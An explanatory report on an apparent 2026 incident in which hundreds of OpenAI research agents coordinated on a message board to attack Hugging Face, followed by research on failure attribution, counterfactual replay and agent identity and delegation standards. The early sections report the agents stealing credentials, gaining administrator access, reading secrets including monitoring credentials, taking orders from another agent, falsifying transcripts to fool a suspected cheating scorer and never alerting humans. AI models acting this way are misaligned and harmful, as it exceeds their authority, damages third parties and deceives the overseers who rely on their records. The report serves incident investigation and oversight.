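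Hugging Face published a fuller timeline on 27 July. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a link blog entry, quotes its main figures of about 17,600 actions, grouped into some 6,280 clusters, between 9 and 13 July. The company recovered the actions from logs that the agents had left in a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts, including 7,677 actions on 11 July, or about one every 11 seconds. At a minute per action, one person would need more than seven 40-hour weeks to check all 17,600. The attack's volume was more unusual than its route, which Elastic, a security company, called familiar. Elastic said that its existing detection rules already covered these types of behaviour.

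Wijk and colleagues investigated from inside OpenAI. They had about 1.2 million entries from the main message board, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to share. Once reassembled, these came to more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked.

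To check whether the transcripts were complete, they took 100 random messages and had an AI model search for the agent that wrote each one. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely author of another six. Each message required a long search because there were no shared identifiers like those in the US audit trail. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

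The two sets of figures count different things, because an agent could take many actions in Hugging Face's systems without posting a message, or post many messages without touching those systems. The number of attackers also depended on the investigators' viewpoint. Hugging Face's timeline describes a single attacker, "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models", while the view from inside OpenAI showed about 700 agents.

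The accounts also give different lengths for the attack. Hugging Face says the agents spent about two and a half days inside its infrastructure, but the actions it recovered cover about four and a half days because the agents had prepared elsewhere. OpenAI says the agents went from running a command on one worker to having administrator access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. Its chronology covers three months, from a stray file that an agent wrote to the package service on 20 April to the clean-up on 20 July. The choice of period affects how much time people seem to have had to intervene. Hugging Face had hours or days, while OpenAI had almost two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the first break-in.

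#### Rebuilding the clock

The transcripts showed roughly when each agent started and finished, but not when it took each step. Wijk and colleagues searched for moments when an agent learned the time, for example by asking its computer for the date. They then spaced the steps between those moments evenly. If an agent learned the time at 10.00 and again at 10.20, and took nine steps in between, they would date the fourth step to 10.08.

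They tested this by hiding known times and estimating them from the others, in about 139,000 trials. The median error was 12 seconds, and the largest was about nine hours, but 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to come in clusters and the estimates are least reliable where known times are sparse.

Timestamps accurate to within twelve seconds are good enough for a history of the attack, but not always for deciding which agent did something first. EU rules require high-frequency traders' clocks to be accurate to within 100 microseconds. At least three agents seem to have found ways to falsify their records before the agent whose method spread across the board, but the investigators accept that inaccurate timestamps could explain this apparent order.

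#### AI models as readers

Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. It used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers could check only some of this by hand. They found mistakes that they had missed for some time, and noticed that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Using a model from another developer would have reduced the worry about lying, but not the other problems. The researchers say they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI help.

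The evidence about the agents' motives is weak. An AI model classified 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and labelled about 60 as mainly trying to understand the scoring and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. The researchers had no time to check these labels carefully and say the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI's report, published on the same day, describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. Both accounts say that an agent found working Hugging Face credentials at about 9.40 on 10 July, but Wijk and colleagues say it found two and OpenAI says 14.

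### Agents giving orders to agents

The main message board began when an agent with an impossible task asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted. About ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and the first agent shared its notes with the newcomer. The new agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while the coordinator was active. The agents that took them often handed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that came from the coordinator, directly or through other agents. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be between 15 and 49 per cent.

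This looks like a delegation chain, but no principal had given the coordinator authority over the other agents. OpenAI had given each agent its own task and told it to use only one particular weakness. The agents may still have treated the coordinator's messages as instructions, because OpenAI had trained them to work together in certain settings.

The agents also had no reliable way to know who was giving orders. Any agent could post under any name, and on 13 July one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. At least 19 agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. A valid signature showed that a message came from whichever agent had first claimed the name, but not that the agent had any right to give orders. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

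The agents occasionally restrained one another. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. In another case, an agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. None did, so it went ahead. No agent warned a human, and the investigators found only three to six cases across all the transcripts in which an agent considered doing so.

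### Who did it?

Many agents carried out the attack together. On 9 July, the agent that founded the board asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. A second agent found some the next day, and early on 11 July it discovered how to get data out of the company's servers. A third reproduced the method and posted it, and a fourth set up a place on the board to organise the work. That afternoon a fifth ran the first commands on a Hugging Face machine. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the board soon joined in. The coordinator with hundreds of assignments was not a main organiser of the attack, and it seems to have lost interest when it found nothing useful.

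Some of these steps were clearly decisive, so this is not purely diffuse causation, but the agents that took them were probably replaceable. An older message board already existed when the founder set up the main one, and agents independently invented personal mailboxes twice. If the second agent had found no credentials, one of the hundreds of others might well have found them a few hours later. An investigator who identified the exact step that opened Hugging Face's systems could therefore still be wrong to conclude that removing the agent responsible would have prevented the attack.

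The model explains more, because it accounts for why so many agents behaved alike. OpenAI had trained its research model to persist and collaborate. It later found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common over one training run. The test also mattered, because it included tasks that no model had ever solved. These were 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, but made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software of its public products. This evidence points back to the people who chose the training, tasks and safeguards.

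The problem of many hands arises again among those people. Some built the test environment, others trained the model, the on-call staff let the June run continue, and someone approved the restart on 7 July. OpenAI does not name them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires an informed person. The responders who saw the message board in June are the most obvious candidates, but it is unclear how well they understood what the agents might do next.

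The company is by far the easiest to identify. A single organisation, OpenAI, ran every agent, which should have been the simplest setting for control. Once the two companies had compared their evidence, principal attribution took less than a day, while causal attribution has taken more than a month and remains incomplete. California's lawsuit will test the legal consequences.

### Falsified transcripts

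Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of the transcripts (about 7 per cent), which showed commands or results that did not match what had happened. The share of individual entries falsified was far smaller. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer that they believed would check their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI was not using such a scorer.

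The researchers found no agent that successfully rewrote an entry after the transcript had recorded it. The falsification happened earlier, so the entries were false when they were recorded. Tamper-evident logs can reveal later changes to an entry, but they cannot show that it was true in the first place.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, which seems to contradict this finding. Both could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators read, but OpenAI does not explain the difference. If it has a second record that the agents never reached, that record would be the better evidence.

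The agents' openness about the falsified entries helped investigators find them. The agents discussed the work on the board and described it in their written reasoning, which they made little effort to disguise. Even so, the first automated search for deception missed the entries, and the investigators discovered them only on their third visit, when they had a nearly complete set of transcripts. The investigators say they may have missed subtler cases, so 7 per cent is a minimum.

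Investigators can deal with this by checking transcripts against records from systems that the agent cannot control. If a transcript shows that an agent downloaded a file, the server that supplied it should have an entry for the download. Hugging Face's reconstruction may have the same weakness, since it recovered the actions from logs in an environment that the agents had used. The evidence that linked the two companies on 20 July was more robust because each company held half of it, so an agent would have had to falsify both sets of records consistently to hide the connection.

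### An investigation on the company's terms

The METR and Redwood team spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment apart from the computing credits. The team and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models had taken part, what the agents did and whether they concealed it. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the quality of the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. The agreed period began on 26 June, but the researchers looked almost entirely at data from 7 July onwards. They could therefore say a lot about the agents but very little about why OpenAI's staff had let the earlier run continue.

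OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published account. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the researchers paraphrased the rest. In return, the researchers could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description, and they reported that it had not. They also did not want to discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

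Critics want independent investigators to have powers like those of an air accident board, which can choose its own questions, demand evidence and publish without the company's consent. These powers would fix the most serious weakness of the METR and Redwood investigation, which is that the company under investigation helped decide what the investigators could examine. A legal duty to report incidents would not be enough, because the outside body that receives the report might still not be allowed to see the evidence.

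Wijk and colleagues nevertheless make a good case for early access. They arrived ten days after OpenAI had made the connection, when its staff were still working out what had happened and could answer questions. They published 44 days after the attack ended, whereas accident boards often take a year or more. Their access also improved, from about 80 transcripts at the start to about 285 soon after. When they warned in their second draft that these covered only a minority of the relevant activity, OpenAI checked, put the figure at roughly 30 per cent, and invited them back to study a much fuller set.

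That outcome depended on OpenAI's goodwill. When the researchers asked for broader data on 3 August, the company at first chose to go ahead without it, saying that it would take too long to assemble. A company with more to hide could have stopped there. But legal powers would not have made the transcripts shorter or the AI readers more reliable, and an accident board would need people who could do this kind of analysis. A board could rely on voluntary access at first and hold its legal powers in reserve.

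### What OpenAI says it has changed

OpenAI says it has extended automated monitoring of its agents' reasoning and actions to the training and testing of its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building tools that can stop a whole class of tests at once, and do so automatically if nobody responds.

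OpenAI is also introducing an incident-response procedure that will set out which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may decide to pause a test or isolate a system. OpenAI says it is restricting network access and placing high-risk code in more strongly isolated environments.

The rule about pausing is probably the most important of these changes. Staff no longer need proof of danger before they pause a run. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring worked, and the alert reached people who correctly traced it to the agents but let the run continue. Knight Capital's engineers had also kept a faulty router connected while they looked for the cause. On 19 July, OpenAI began shutting down the tests about five and a half hours after the first alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had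 raised the alert.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for. The system may do less well against agents that disguise their reasoning, and frequent false alarms would tempt staff to dismiss alerts quickly. The METR and Redwood investigators could not assess OpenAI's new measures, which were outside their scope.

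## Experiments on finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

Even with a complete log, an investigator can't establish the cause of a failure without knowing what would have happened if one of the agents had acted differently. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well AI models can work this out, mostly on web and office tasks that agents had failed. These tests are easier than most real investigations because the researchers control every agent, know that the task failed and can often rerun it.

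### Reading the log

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes Who&When as the first benchmark, or standard set of test cases, for this problem. The benchmark appeared in 2025 and contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. People read each log and marked the decisive error, which is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. An AI model then has to name the same step and the agent that took it.

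The benchmark's creators tried three ways of searching a log. In the first, the model reads the whole log and then gives its answer. In the second, it reads one step at a time and checks after each whether the decisive error has occurred. The third is a binary search, in which the model chooses which half of the log contains the error and repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left, so a log of 64 steps takes six choices. Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent, but was right only a little over half the time. Going step by step worked best for naming the step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the original step accuracies as 25.5 per cent for automatically designed teams of agents and 8.8 per cent for teams designed by people.

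Naming the agent that caused a failure is easier than naming the step. An agent usually acts several times, so a model can pick the wrong step and still get the agent right, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. In a log of 60 steps by three equally active agents, a random guess has a one in three chance of finding the agent and a one in 60 chance of finding the step.

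Later systems did better. *AgenTracer* trained a small model on failures created or labelled by rerunning tasks. The model beat two much larger commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18.18 per cent on Who&When. Naagarajan and Streif report that the best published step accuracy by October 2026 was 52 per cent for the automatically designed teams and 28 per cent for the others.

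### One wrong figure, three agents

Suppose a company uses three agents to reorder a spare part. A research agent looks up last year's sales but copies 12,000 from the wrong row instead of 1,200. A second agent summarises the research and repeats the figure. A third orders 12,000 parts from a supplier that does not accept returns. An investigator can test each step by going back to it, correcting it and letting the later agents carry on:

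| Step corrected | New action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look-up | Finds 1,200 | The summary says 1,200 and the company orders 1,200 |
| 2. Summary | Says 1,200 | The company orders 1,200 |
| 3. Order | Orders 1,200 | The right number of parts arrives |

This method is called counterfactual replay. In this example, correcting any one of the three steps would have prevented the failure. The decisive error is the earliest such step, the look-up. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that several steps may qualify and chooses the earliest because the benchmark's labels do. The replays alone don't single out the look-up from the other two steps.

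Some of the three corrections are also less realistic than others. The summary agent could have written 1,200 only by going back to the sales data. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step in much the same way, but assumes that an all-knowing adviser can supply the ideal action at every step. This assumption hides the difference between an agent that made a mistake and one that had little chance of noticing someone else's mistake.

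*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead defines the step to find as the one at which failure became inevitable. In the example this is the order, because the purchasing agent could still have checked the figure before then. A model that names the look-up would therefore be marked right on one benchmark and wrong on another.

### Whether the scores are comparable

Scores from different benchmarks are not comparable, and a high score may require no skill. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents that serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Most of the failures were omissions, where the agent gave up before finishing and no single action had ruined the task. The convention is to label an omission at the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end of the log. On three sets of these failures, a rule that always names the last step, without reading the log, was right between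 67 and 96 per cent of the time.

In a larger set of 596 failures, replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66. On confirmed cases, always naming the last step did little better than chance. An AI judge scored 41 per cent on a set of airline failures. Its score rose to 85 per cent when the researchers told it that the labels treated giving up as the decisive step, although they gave it no more information about the runs.

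They propose that researchers report how far a method beats the best such rule. On Who&When, always naming the first step scores 16 per cent on the automatically designed teams, and always naming the last scores 12 per cent on the others. The best published results, 52 and 28 per cent respectively, are well above these figures, so they reflect some ability to read a log.

Human experts often disagree about which step caused a failure. Three specialists hired by In and colleagues independently labelled 289 logs, without guidance on what a correct run should look like, and differed on the step in up to about 60 per cent of cases. For example, a specialist who expects agents to search the web first may object when an agent writes code first, while another may find that reasonable.

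*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found much closer agreement. All three labellers chose exactly the same point in 73.88 per cent of 536 failed runs, and at least two did so in 95.90 per cent. But the labellers had practised together on examples and had instructions to choose the earliest point where the log supported a repair, so some of the agreement probably comes from sharing a rule.

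According to In and colleagues, models are better at this work than their Who&When scores suggest, because the benchmark accepts only one answer and counts other reasonable answers as mistakes. In their own tests, models that answered several times found many of the steps that experts had chosen. The criticism is fair, but a test that allows several attempts and accepts several answers is also easier to pass.

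### Running the failure again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a log alone is not enough to tell a cause of failure from something that happened alongside it. They want researchers to restore the system to its state before the suspected step, change one thing and let the system continue. Many methods define a cause by this test but never run it. The AI judge in *Who Broke the System?*, for instance, reasons about what a correction would have done without trying it.

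*Who&When Pro* avoids the need for human labels by planting the errors. It replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen point, inserts one mistake and lets the run fail. This has produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. A planted error may be easier to isolate than the cause of a natural failure, which can contain several mistakes.

#### Why one replay is not enough

Agents often behave differently when they run the same task twice. Suppose the purchasing agent sometimes questions an unusually large order, so that one in five replays of the spare-parts run succeeds without any correction. An investigator who tries three useless corrections, once each, has a roughly 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8³) of seeing at least one appear to work.

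Luan and colleagues measured this problem on web tasks, with the model's randomness setting at zero. When they restarted their 536 failed runs from the beginning, the same failure recurred only 67.97 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 80.78 per cent when they replayed the recorded events up to the labelled step and ran the agents live from there. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once.

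A rerun can get the right answer without fixing the fault, so an investigator who looks only at the final answer could wrongly record a repair. One task asked how often Chicago had snow on New Year's Eve over ten years, but the agents failed to retrieve the weather data. On a rerun they still had no data, so they used general knowledge of the climate to answer 30 per cent, which happened to be right.

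#### The best current results

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, allow for luck by replaying each failure with and without the correction. An AI model reads the log of a failed run, chooses a step and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue, five times in all. It then does the same five times with the agent's original action. The score is:

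(successes with the new action ÷ 5) − (successes with the original action ÷ 5)

If four of five runs succeeded with a corrected look-up and one of five with the original, the score would be 80 − 20, or 60 percentage points.

The failures came from single agents handling refunds and product recalls in a simulated online shop, so the models had to find only the step. Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models across 62 failures, with 51.3 points (95 per cent confidence interval 40 to 63). There were five failures that no model repaired. The ranking means little, because no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers also ran the four Claude models below their highest setting.

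The models differed far more in their use of tokens, the small pieces in which they process text, than in their scores. The average log was 14,347 tokens long. Grok 4.7 used an average of another 38,820 tokens to reason about each failure, while GPT-6.1 Sol used 3,385 and scored 45.2 points. Scoring each diagnosis also required ten replays.

In one of the runs, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed to send a correct email. Thirteen models read the complete log of this run. Nine rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five out of five replays. Three made the agent read an order it had skipped at step 34, and it succeeded in one to three replays. The remaining model changed the amount of a refund at step 42, which caused all five replays to fail, although three out of five had succeeded with the original refund.

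Agreement between models also did not reliably predict what would work. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87 per cent of cases, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth for repairs.

The results may not apply to stronger agents or other kinds of work. One small model produced 41 of the 62 failures, and the researchers kept only failures that recurred reliably. They also tried to collect failures from a more capable agent, but it passed 92 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt, and they got no usable cases.

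Canale and Soulis also tested whether a model that can explain a failure can prevent one. They showed five models a run as it unfolded and let each replace one action, such as a refund or an email, before it took effect. The models did not know whether the run would fail. On the 62 failing runs, GPT-6.1 Sol improved the success rate by 30.6 points, compared with 45.2 when it read the finished log. It tended to step in early and make the agent read something, and the agent could still make the same mistake later. The other three models that took both tests showed no clear difference between them, so the gap may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol.

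#### Whether the replay matches the original

A replay is good evidence only if it starts from the same conditions as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a program that followed fixed instructions and used tools that failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored them from exact copies. The restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 cases when they failed 20 per cent of the time.

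The copies did not record how far the program had got through the long sequence from which software takes its random numbers. When the researchers restored that position too, every difference disappeared. Five replays from the same copy had always matched one another, so an investigator who compared only the replays would have missed the error. However, none of the differences changed the final result of a task, and the test involved no AI model, so it is unclear how much they would matter in practice.

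In a real dispute, the investigator may not be able to restore the conditions. A company that runs every agent can, in principle, save and restart all of them, but in the server purchase the buyer would need the broker and the supplier to restart theirs. The buyer could replace those two agents with simulated ones, but the result would depend on how well the simulations imitated the originals. Replay also wouldn't help much if the agents had falsified their transcripts and the investigator had no independent record to check them against.

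### When no single correction is enough

Suppose the spare-parts run contains two unrelated mistakes. The research agent finds the wrong quantity, and the purchasing agent sends the order to a warehouse that has closed. The company needs the right number of parts at an open warehouse, so correcting only the quantity or only the address would not fix the order. The set *K* is therefore empty and there is no decisive error, although both mistakes matter.

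In a 2004 paper, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure that handles such cases. A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that party's act decisive. For the wrong quantity, *k* is 1, because the quantity determines whether the task succeeds once someone has corrected the address. The wrong quantity and the wrong address each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

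Their best-known illustration is an election with 11 voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of the six winning voters could have changed the result by switching sides, so *k* is 0 and each has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result. Five others would first have to switch, making it 6–5, so *k* is 5 and each voter has degree 1/(5 + 1), or 1/6.

The measure also applies when many agents cause an outcome together. Suppose 1,000 shopping agents switch to the same energy supplier, whose price rises if at least 600 switch. Any one agent's switch would be decisive only if 400 of the others had not switched, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/401. This fits the intuition that every agent contributed, but none contributed much.

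Degrees of responsibility do not add up to 1 (in the 6–5 vote they add up to 6), so a court could not use them directly to divide a bill. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead uses Shapley values, which divide a fixed total. To calculate them, an investigator makes the corrections in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the result. In the example with two mistakes, whichever correction comes second turns failure into success. Each comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2. The researchers have checked this method only on artificial cases with known answers.

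Finding combinations of mistakes can take many replays. The failed runs in ReplayRCA had 66 steps on average. For a run of that length, testing a correction five times at each step would take 330 replays. Testing each of the 2,145 pairs of steps five times would take 10,725, and a failure may involve three or more mistakes. An investigator would first have to use the log to narrow down which steps to test.

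### Cause and blame

The agent that took the decisive step may have done what someone told it to do. In the spare-parts example, suppose a manager had directed the research agent to a spreadsheet with the wrong column headings. Replay would still identify the look-up as the decisive step, because correcting it prevents the failure. But the agent read the figure it was told to read, and the log may not record the manager's instruction as a step. In most of these benchmarks, an answer consists only of an agent and a step, so it cannot name the manager.

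Investigators can test for bad inputs by changing what an agent sees without changing the agent. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method that keeps everything before a decision fixed, edits the information the agent sees at that point and compares its choices. If the summary agent writes 1,200 whenever it receives 1,200, the fault is in its input. Whether it should also have checked the figure depends on the job it was given.

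Bad inputs can make agents fail much more often. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite the ChainSWE experiment, in which coding agents had to fix a series of bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9 per cent when they started from correct code, but 36.5 per cent when they inherited the results of earlier attempts. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of about 10,000 runs in which a badly specified plan did more harm than having no plan. It also reports that poor coordination and system design are as harmful as errors by an individual model. An investigator who looked only at the agent that made the last mistake would miss all these causes.

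Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately from responsibility, because blame depends on what people knew when they acted. For example, in a firing squad of ten soldiers, only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The soldier with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. As far as each soldier knew, he had a one in ten chance of killing the prisoner, so all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

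A person's degree of blame is their degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. If the manager thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the spreadsheet would lead to a wrong order, and her choice of spreadsheet would be decisive in that case, her degree of blame is 0.6. If she had no reason to doubt the spreadsheet, it is close to 0. A careless manager who never thought about the risk would also score close to 0, unless the investigator uses the probability she should have had in mind. The investigator cannot get that probability from a replay, and would need to know what the manager had been told about the spreadsheet and whether checking it was part of her job.

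## Agent identities, signed delegation and tamper-evident records

An investigator who has found the step that caused a failure still has to find out whose agent took it. Many companies cannot tell from their records, because their agents share an account or work under an employee's login. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Forty-three per cent said their organisations used shared service accounts for agents, 31 per cent said agents worked under human users' identities, and 68 per cent said their organisations could not clearly tell agents' actions from people's. Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so it had an interest in alarming answers. Strata, another vendor, found that only 28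 per cent of those it surveyed could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor.

An agent that uses a person's login also gets that person's permissions. If it uses a finance director's login, it can do whatever she can do, and the log attributes the agent's actions to her.

### What an identity must distinguish

Suppose a traveller called Daniel uses a travel company's agent, and it books the wrong flight. The question "which AI did this?" has several possible answers, and each is useful for something different:

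| What the record names | Example | What people can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider's model, version 5.2 | Find other agents that may have the same fault |
| Agent | The travel planner, version 3.1, with its instructions and tools | Correct the instructions or tools |
| Running instance | The copy that began working for Daniel at 9.00 on 3 March | Stop that copy and leave the others running |
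| Owner | The travel company's head of bookings | Ask a person for an explanation |

The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on only two models. Investigators could have identified OpenAI from the models' names, but not the agent that found the credentials.

In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own ID, much as each aircraft has a registration as well as a model name. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), such IDs are meant to link instances to accountable parties. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues included IDs in a larger set of shared systems outside the agents. These systems would also shape how agents interact and help people detect and repair harm.

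Standards bodies then took up the problem. The OpenID Foundation, which is behind a widely used standard for signing in to websites, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in 2025. According to The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation warns of security flaws in AI agent identity*, the paper recommends that companies use proven protocols for agents and manage agents through the same identity systems as other users.

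The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still at an early stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked for advice on a possible project in February, and received over 600 responses according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. By mid-November NIST had published a summary of the comments but not a draft project description, as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* shows. (The NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which it now writes in place of AI.)

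The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a more detailed text. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply existing standards to agents. An IETF working group adopted this draft and replaced it in September with its own version, known as AIMS. AIMS is still a draft and is not legally binding.

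Kasselman and colleagues require every agent to have exactly one identifier. In existing systems of this kind, several running copies of a program can share an identifier, so the log must also include a number for each task. Their draft's minimum log entry includes a number for each transaction or request.

Any program can claim an identifier, so the agent's software also needs a secret key to sign its messages, and a trusted party must vouch that the key belongs to that agent. On the message board in the Hugging Face attack, agents signed their messages but nobody vouched for the names. The IETF draft calls for credentials that expire quickly. It rejects static API keys, which are long-lived passwords for software, because anyone who copies one can use it. In Strata's survey, 44 per cent of respondents used static API keys for agents.

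The draft also bars the language model from access to the agent's credentials. The surrounding software holds the key and signs the model's requests. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page therefore cannot make the model reveal the key, but might still make it request a harmful action that the software signs.

An agent also needs a link to a person. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes ownership, which binds an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. For example, someone can delegate a booking to a travel agent without owning it or being able to explain how it works.

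### One booking and two tokens

Daniel asks the travel agent to arrange three days in Oslo for up to €900. The agent plans the trip and hands the flight to a booking agent, which deals with the airline. If Daniel gave the travel agent his airline password, the airline couldn't tell the agent's actions from his.

OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to someone's account, avoids this. Daniel signs in to an authorisation server, sees what the travel agent wants to do and approves it. The server then issues a token, a short signed statement of who may do what and until when. The travel agent presents this token to the booking agent along with its request. The booking agent returns to the server, presents the token and its own credential, and receives a second token for use at the airline. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), also known as RFC 8693, defines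 this exchange. In simplified form, the tokens contain:

| Field | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Daniel | Daniel |
| Current actor | Travel agent | Booking agent |
| Earlier actor | None | Travel agent |
| Where it is valid | Booking agent | Airline |
| Permission | Book a flight and hotel, up to €900 | Book one flight to Oslo, up to €400 |
| Expires | 10.00 | 9.25 |

The subject is the person the agents are working for, and the current actor is the agent making the request. *AI Identity* (2026) contrasts this with impersonation, in which an agent reuses the user's token, which removes accountability. With separate fields, the airline can record that the booking agent bought the ticket on Daniel's behalf.

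The second token also mentions the travel agent, because RFC 8693 allows each exchange to add another actor to the history. But under the standard, earlier actors are for information only. The airline must decide whether to accept the request using only the current actor and the token's main fields, so it cannot refuse the booking on the grounds that it distrusts the travel agent.

The history is also weak evidence. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that RFC 8693 does not define how to preserve and check a chain through successive exchanges. The server signs the second token as a whole, but the travel agent need not sign its own entry. An investigator therefore has to trust that the server recorded the earlier step correctly, and if the chain involves several companies and servers, has to trust all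 of them. *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every service along such a chain trace the authority back to the original person. Prasad and colleagues propose one, but it is still a draft.

#### Narrowing the permission

The booking agent's token covers less than the travel agent's, which limits the damage if the booking agent makes a mistake or an attacker takes it over. The server has to set this narrower limit. *Bounded Agents* (2026) stresses that recording a delegation chain does not narrow the permissions passed along it, and that OAuth's delegation tools do not themselves compute a smaller permission at each handoff. A carelessly configured server could let the booking agent spend the full €900.

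Some tokens let the agents narrow permissions themselves. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes two types, macaroons and Biscuits, that any holder can restrict further and no holder can widen. A macaroon does this with a series of codes. The issuer has a secret key *K* and computes the first code from the key and the token's original text. Each holder who adds a restriction computes a new code from the previous one:

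*s*₀ = MAC(*K*, "Oslo trip, up to €900")

*s*₁ = MAC(*s*₀, "flights only")

*s*₂ = MAC(*s*₁, "up to €400")

MAC is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The travel agent adds "flights only" and passes on *s*₁ without *s*₀. The booking agent can add further restrictions, but to remove "flights only" it would need *s*₀, which it cannot work out from *s*₁. The issuer knows *K*, so it can recompute the series and check that the final code matches.

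Narrow permissions can still be dangerous in combination. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read documents and send email. A token that lists both permissions does not stop the agent from emailing a confidential document to an outsider. Repetition causes a similar problem, since a limit of €400 on each booking does not prevent ten bookings. *Provable Authority* proposes that the server keep a running total and reserve the money before it issues a single-use credential.

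#### Expiry and withdrawal

If Daniel cancels the trip at 9.10, the server can refuse to issue the second token. If the server issues that token at 9.20 and Daniel cancels at 9.22, the airline could still accept it until it expires at 9.25, because many services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the server. The airline could check every token with the server, but that would add a delay and show the server each time Daniel's agents use one. Kasselman and colleagues describe another option, in which the server sends out withdrawal notices and every service that receives one must stop using the old permission. Neither method can undo the purchase once the airline has issued the ticket.

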